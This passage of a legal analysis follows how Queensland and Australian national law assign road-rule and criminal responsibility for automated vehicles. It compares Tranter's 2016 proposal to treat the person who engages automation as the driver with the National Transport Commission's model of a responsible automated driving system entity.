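Tranter's position has shifted. In 2016 he assumed that courts would treat an ADS as a "restricted computer" under section 408E. Mark Brady was also optimistic, and his *Is Australian Law Adaptable to Automated Vehicles?* (2019) found the legal framework "fairly well adapted" to the technology. In 2021 Tranter, Brady and Andry Rakotonirainy published an article on interference with automated vehicles under Commonwealth criminal law. Brady and Tranter cite it in *Submission Automated Vehicle Safety Reforms* (2024), where they call third-party interference a serious safety issue. They recommend specific interference offences in the planned national automated vehicle law. They also want that law to declare every ADS a "restricted computer" under Commonwealth, state and territory criminal law.

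The submission justifies the new offences by the need for clarity and strong deterrence. They wouldn't solve the problem Tranter stressed in 2016, which was finding hackers and proving what they did. The request to criminalise interference with signals sent to and from an ADS is more useful. Someone who jams those signals may never access the car's computer, and if the car stops safely in response, they may not have created the danger that section 328A requires.

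Until 1 March 2027, the three links apply to the person in the vehicle roughly as follows:

| NHTSA level | Driver (road rules) | In charge of (section 79) | Operates (section 328A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3, system engaged | Probably not for the system's own decisions | Yes | Yes if they misuse the system; probably if they fail to take over |
| 4 | No | Probably, if alone in their own car | Unclear, but likely to have an excuse if the malfunction was unexpected |

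## What did Tranter propose, and what did Australian reformers do with it?

Tranter proposed closing the gaps in the road rules by widening the definition of "driver" to include a person who puts an automated vehicle in motion. He borrowed the idea from California. A 2012 Californian statute defines the operator of an automated vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who causes the automation to engage. Tranter says Californian law counts the operator as a driver.

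Tranter's own summary differs slightly from the Californian wording, because it treats whoever engaged the automation as the driver. If a man sits in the driver's seat while his wife, in the back, tells the car where to go, he is the operator under the Californian wording, but she is the driver under Tranter's summary. A parent at home who sends an empty car to collect a child from school would be the driver under both versions, although Tranter writes only about occupants.

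The American laws Tranter drew on dealt mainly with testing. Nevada passed the first in 2011, and Florida and California followed in 2012. Nevada required a human on board who could take control, a bond from the company running the test, and a special licence endorsement for the operator. Tranter took the requirement for a human on board as a sign that American legislatures were reluctant to allow NHTSA level 4 vehicles at all. It is fair to hold a person who tests a vehicle responsible for what it does, because they have agreed to supervise it, but it is harder to justify the same rule for a commuter asleep in a car that needs no supervision.

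### What the amendment fixes and what it costs

The amendment would give police someone to ticket. If a level 3 car entered a blocked intersection, the person who switched on the system would have breached rule 128. If a level 4 car ran a stop sign, the occupant who started the trip would be liable. Tranter thought this would influence manufacturers indirectly, because owners who risk fines would expect their cars to follow Queensland's rules.

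Tranter also thought the amendment would remove the risk that using automation is itself an offence under rule 297 (proper control) or section 83 (due care and attention). He says a person who correctly engages a level 2 or 3 system would be deemed to have proper control and to be driving with due care. But the Californian definition determines only who the driver is, not whether that driver has proper control. At level 2 the human is already the driver, so the amendment changes nothing. At level 3 it increases the human's risk of breaching rule 297, because someone who might not have counted as the driver would now be a driver with no hands on the wheel. To get the result he wanted, Tranter needed a second provision stating that using the system as intended counts as proper control.

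Tranter wanted liability to keep the occupant aware enough to step in before the car broke a rule. The drawback at level 3 is that the occupant has to keep watching the road, which the technology is meant to make unnecessary. A cautious owner would therefore use a level 3 car as if it were a level 2 car.

At level 4, the new definition would disadvantage people who can't drive if Queensland also applied it to licensing, because at least one occupant would need a licence. A blind woman could then ride alone in a taxi but not in her own self-driving car, even though she is one of the people who would benefit most from having one.

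Tranter argued that the amendment suits the period of transition. He thought that relaxing the licensing and drink-driving laws was "probably some way off" and would depend on how common and trusted level 4 vehicles became. He noted that American scholars expected liability to shift from occupants to manufacturers.

Tranter accepted that it seems unfair to hold an occupant strictly liable for dangerous acts caused by a malfunction they knew nothing about. He raised this concern only about dangerous driving, which the amendment doesn't cover. An occupant ticketed for a software error at an intersection is no more at fault, though much less is at stake.

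Tranter's amendment is easier to reconcile with the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic than a law that lets a computer drive, though he didn't claim this advantage. The convention requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, and his amendment keeps a human driver in every occupied vehicle. Tranter discussed the convention as a problem for European reform, but Australia is also a party to it.

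### The submission to the Staysafe committee

Two months before the article appeared, Tranter and Brady (2016) put the same proposal to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry in *Submission to the Staysafe (Road Safety) Committee of NSW*. They applied the analysis to that state's road rules, using the same traffic-jam example and identifying the same problem with rule 297. They recommended the Californian definition, which they said could update the rules "without any further widespread changes".

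The submission's translation into SAE levels causes a problem. Tranter and Brady treat levels 3 and 4 together, as vehicles with a human in the driver's seat who supervises or can take over, but a level 4 vehicle needs no such human and may not even have a driver's seat. By October 2017 a driverless shuttle with no manual controls was on trial in Darwin.

They also forecast when the technology would arrive:

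- The first fully driverless vehicle would be available in Australia in 2020 or 2021.
- Human-driven and driverless vehicles would share the roads until about 2035. During this period the states would introduce a less demanding licence for people who use only driverless vehicles.
- After 2035 the whole fleet would be driverless, and governments would repeal what remained of the road rules, driver licensing and individual fault-based liability.

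The first date passed without a car that could drive itself anywhere. Tranter and Brady had expected fast adoption because features such as automatic braking were quickly moving from luxury cars to ordinary ones. They thought driverless technology would take 15 to 20 years to spread through the fleet, rather than the 30 years that earlier research, based largely on seatbelts, had suggested.

Tranter and Brady expected the period of partial automation to be very short, and they advised regulators to plan for fully driverless vehicles instead of working through the levels of automation one by one. Yet their amendment works best for partial automation, because in a fully driverless car it makes a passenger responsible for a car they can't supervise.

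### The National Transport Commission's alternative

In November 2016 Australia's transport ministers asked the National Transport Commission (NTC) for options to reform driving law. NTC staff had already found more than 700 provisions in transport legislation that could obstruct highly automated vehicles. The NTC's discussion paper *Changing driving laws to support automated vehicles* (October 2017) lists Tranter's article in its references but does not cite it in the body. The listing shows that the NTC knew of the article, but not that it relied on it. The two share some reasoning, including the use of *Tink v Francis* to decide who is driving, but any lawyer would have started with that case.

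The discussion paper does cite a submission from Griffith Law School, where Tranter then worked, to an earlier NTC consultation. In it, the law school supported making the human occupant or operator responsible for obeying the road rules, and argued that this would lead consumers to put pressure on manufacturers. Tranter makes the same argument, but the NTC attributes the submission only to the law school.

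The NTC considered five candidates to be responsible for an ADS: the human who must be ready to take over, the operator, the registered operator (usually the owner), the manufacturer, and an automated driving system entity (ADSE). It used "operator" to mean the person who sets the vehicle in motion or the business that runs a fleet, so making the operator responsible closely resembles Tranter's proposal. One advantage of this option is that an operator can keep the software up to date and have the sensors repaired. But the NTC thought it could be unfair, because the operator might not be in the vehicle or might have used it exactly as designed. It also expected the option to discourage people from buying automated vehicles and to make manufacturers less concerned about compliance.

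It preferred the ADSE. Under a planned safety assurance system, a company would have to certify that its ADS was safe and could obey the road rules before a vehicle using it was allowed on Australian roads. Having certified this, the company would be responsible for the driving whenever the ADS was engaged, at SAE levels 3, 4 and 5.

The ADSE would be responsible only for the driving, and other duties would go to people who could perform them. For example, a parent or another adult passenger could be responsible for a child's seatbelt. This would fill the gap that leaves nobody responsible for an unbuckled toddler in a driverless car. Tranter's amendment would also fill it, by making one of the adults the driver.

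The NTC proposed that rule 297 shouldn't apply to an ADS, because the rule deals with human failings such as inattention. It noted that enforcement agencies interpret proper control by a human driver as sitting in the driver's seat with one hand on the steering wheel. Tranter therefore had good reason to worry about hands-free driving at level 2. For automation already on sale, the NTC delivered national enforcement guidelines in November 2017 rather than redefining "driver".

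The NTC proposed exempting people from drink-driving offences when they start or ride in a vehicle without manual controls because, like taxi passengers, they can't drive it. Someone who starts a vehicle that has a steering wheel would not be exempt, because they might decide to take over while drunk. The drunk woman outside the pub in Tranter's example would therefore still commit an offence in most cars that people own. Detailed consideration of criminal law was outside the NTC's scope, so it didn't address Tranter's questions about dangerous driving.

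### Other countries' answers

The NTC's survey of foreign law shows how quickly the American models had changed. By 2017 California, the source of Tranter's definition, was moving away from the result he wanted by drafting regulations that made manufacturers responsible. Other places stayed closer to his approach. The table uses SAE levels.

| Place, in 2017 | Level 3, system engaged | Levels 4 and 5, system engaged |
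|---|---|---|
| Germany | The human remains the driver | The human remains the driver at level 4; the law doesn't cover level 5 |
| California (draft) | The manufacturer is responsible within approved conditions | The manufacturer is responsible within approved conditions |
| Tennessee | The human is the driver | The ADS is the driver |
| Nevada | The person who engaged the ADS is the driver | The person who engaged the ADS is the driver only if they own the vehicle |
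| Georgia | Not covered | The person who causes the vehicle to move is the operator, but needs no licence |
| North Carolina | Not covered | The registered owner is responsible for moving violations |

Georgia's law comes closest to what Tranter proposed for fully driverless cars, and it avoids the most serious drawback by making the person who starts the trip responsible without requiring them to be able to drive. Nevada's law also covers operators who aren't in the vehicle, so it would apply to the parent who sends a car to the school.

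### The blocked intersection under each model

The level 3 car might again follow a queue into an intersection when the road beyond is full, this time while the human is answering email.

Under Tranter's amendment, the human is the driver and has breached rule 128. A police officer doesn't need to know whether the system was on, because the same person is liable either way. But the human could have avoided the fine only by watching the road, and paying it doesn't correct the software. If every car of that model makes the same mistake, hundreds of owners will pay separate fines.

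Under the NTC model the ADS is in control and the ADSE is responsible. The human has done nothing wrong unless they ignored a request to take over. The authorities would have to show that the ADS was engaged, which would require reliable records from the car. They could send the infringement notice directly to the ADSE, or to the registered operator, who would then nominate the ADSE.

An ordinary traffic fine means little to a large company. The NTC gave the example of a $159 infringement notice for an incorrect turn in Victoria, and admitted that enforcement agencies might not bother to pursue companies over such sums. It suggested treating breaches as evidence of a wider safety problem. A regulator could then require the company to fix the fault across the fleet and, as a last resort, withdraw approval for the system.

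The strongest reason to prefer the NTC model is that the company, unlike an occupant answering email, can correct the software. Consumer pressure gives it little incentive to do so, since buyers have no practical way to test how a car behaves at thousands of intersections. Tranter's model is cheaper and quicker to adopt. Queensland could have done so by amending a definition, whereas the NTC model needs a regulator, a certification scheme and agreement among nine governments.

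### What ministers decided in 2018

Ministers chose the larger reform in May 2018, when they approved the 11 recommendations in the National Transport Commission's policy paper *Changing driving laws to support automated vehicles* (2018), which lists Tranter's article in its bibliography. They agreed that when an automated driving system is engaged at SAE level 3, 4 or 5, the system is in control and the automated driving system entity (ADSE) is responsible for complying with the driving rules.

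The NTC's main change from its discussion paper was to recommend a purpose-built national law. In 2017 it had leaned towards expanding the existing definition of "driver" to include an engaged ADS. Tranter wanted to expand the same definition, but to include a person rather than a machine. The NTC made its recommendation after receiving 41 submissions. Contributors had repeatedly warned against forcing radically new concepts into legislation designed for human drivers. Tranter and Brady, by contrast, thought a single amendment would be enough for the time being.

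Almost all the submissions supported reform, but the Truck Industry Council wanted a human driver to remain in control and responsible at every level of automation. This is even stricter than Tranter's position because it rules out empty vehicles. Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads was one of three contributors that asked who would be responsible for software updates. The NTC replied that its draft safety criteria would require the ADSE to disengage an ADS if the owner failed to install a safety-critical update.

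At level 3, ministers agreed that the human must hold a licence, stay sober and remain alert enough to take over without undue delay. These duties match what Tranter thought the law should require at that level, but the human wouldn't be responsible for the system's mistakes. The NTC also proposed generally allowing the human no more distractions than an ordinary driver, except on built-in equipment that the ADS can override. The person answering email could therefore use the dashboard screen but not a hand-held phone.

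For drink driving, ministers kept the distinction between vehicles with and without manual controls, and left the states and territories to write it into their own laws. They postponed decisions on offences and penalties for ADSEs until 2019, and wanted the whole regulatory system in place by 2020.

### Tranter's position in 2024

The national law was still a proposal in 2024, when Brady and Tranter responded to a consultation on its design. They supported a national law, a national safety regulator and corporate responsibility through ADSEs, and compared the scheme with the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. They didn't revive Tranter's idea of treating the person who engages the automation as the driver. He had offered it as a first step and had left manufacturer liability open, so this isn't necessarily a reversal. But he now supported a system that makes a company responsible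 from SAE level 3 upwards, whereas he had once wanted the occupant to pay the fine.

Brady and Tranter were mainly concerned that an ADSE might not last as long as its cars. General Motors had recently left the Australian market, and a company might support its software for only ten years, as some technology firms do. In January 2023, 43 per cent of Australia's registered vehicles were more than ten years old. If an ADSE withdrew and its ADS had to be switched off, a car without manual controls would become worthless. They expected this to harm poorer and remote communities most, especially First Nations people, who often depend on old second-hand cars.

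They suggested three remedies:

- requiring ADSEs to maintain certification for at least 20 years, although this fails if the company leaves the country
- requiring every vehicle with an ADS to be capable of being driven manually once the ADS is decommissioned
- creating an "ADSE of last resort", perhaps funded by licence fees, to support abandoned systems.

The second remedy could undermine the drink-driving exemption that ministers approved in 2018, which applies only to vehicles without manual controls. If every vehicle had to have manual controls, nobody would qualify unless the law also exempted vehicles whose controls stayed locked while the ADS was in service.

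Tranter's 2016 amendment avoids the problem of disappearing companies because every trip has someone who started it. That person could pay a fine but couldn't repair software its maker had abandoned, so they would be a poor substitute for an ADSE.

Queensland has adopted neither model in its road rules, and its 2026 drink-driving bill, as introduced, lacks the exemption that ministers approved eight years earlier. A drunk person who starts a privately owned car with no steering wheel would therefore probably still be in charge of it under section 79.
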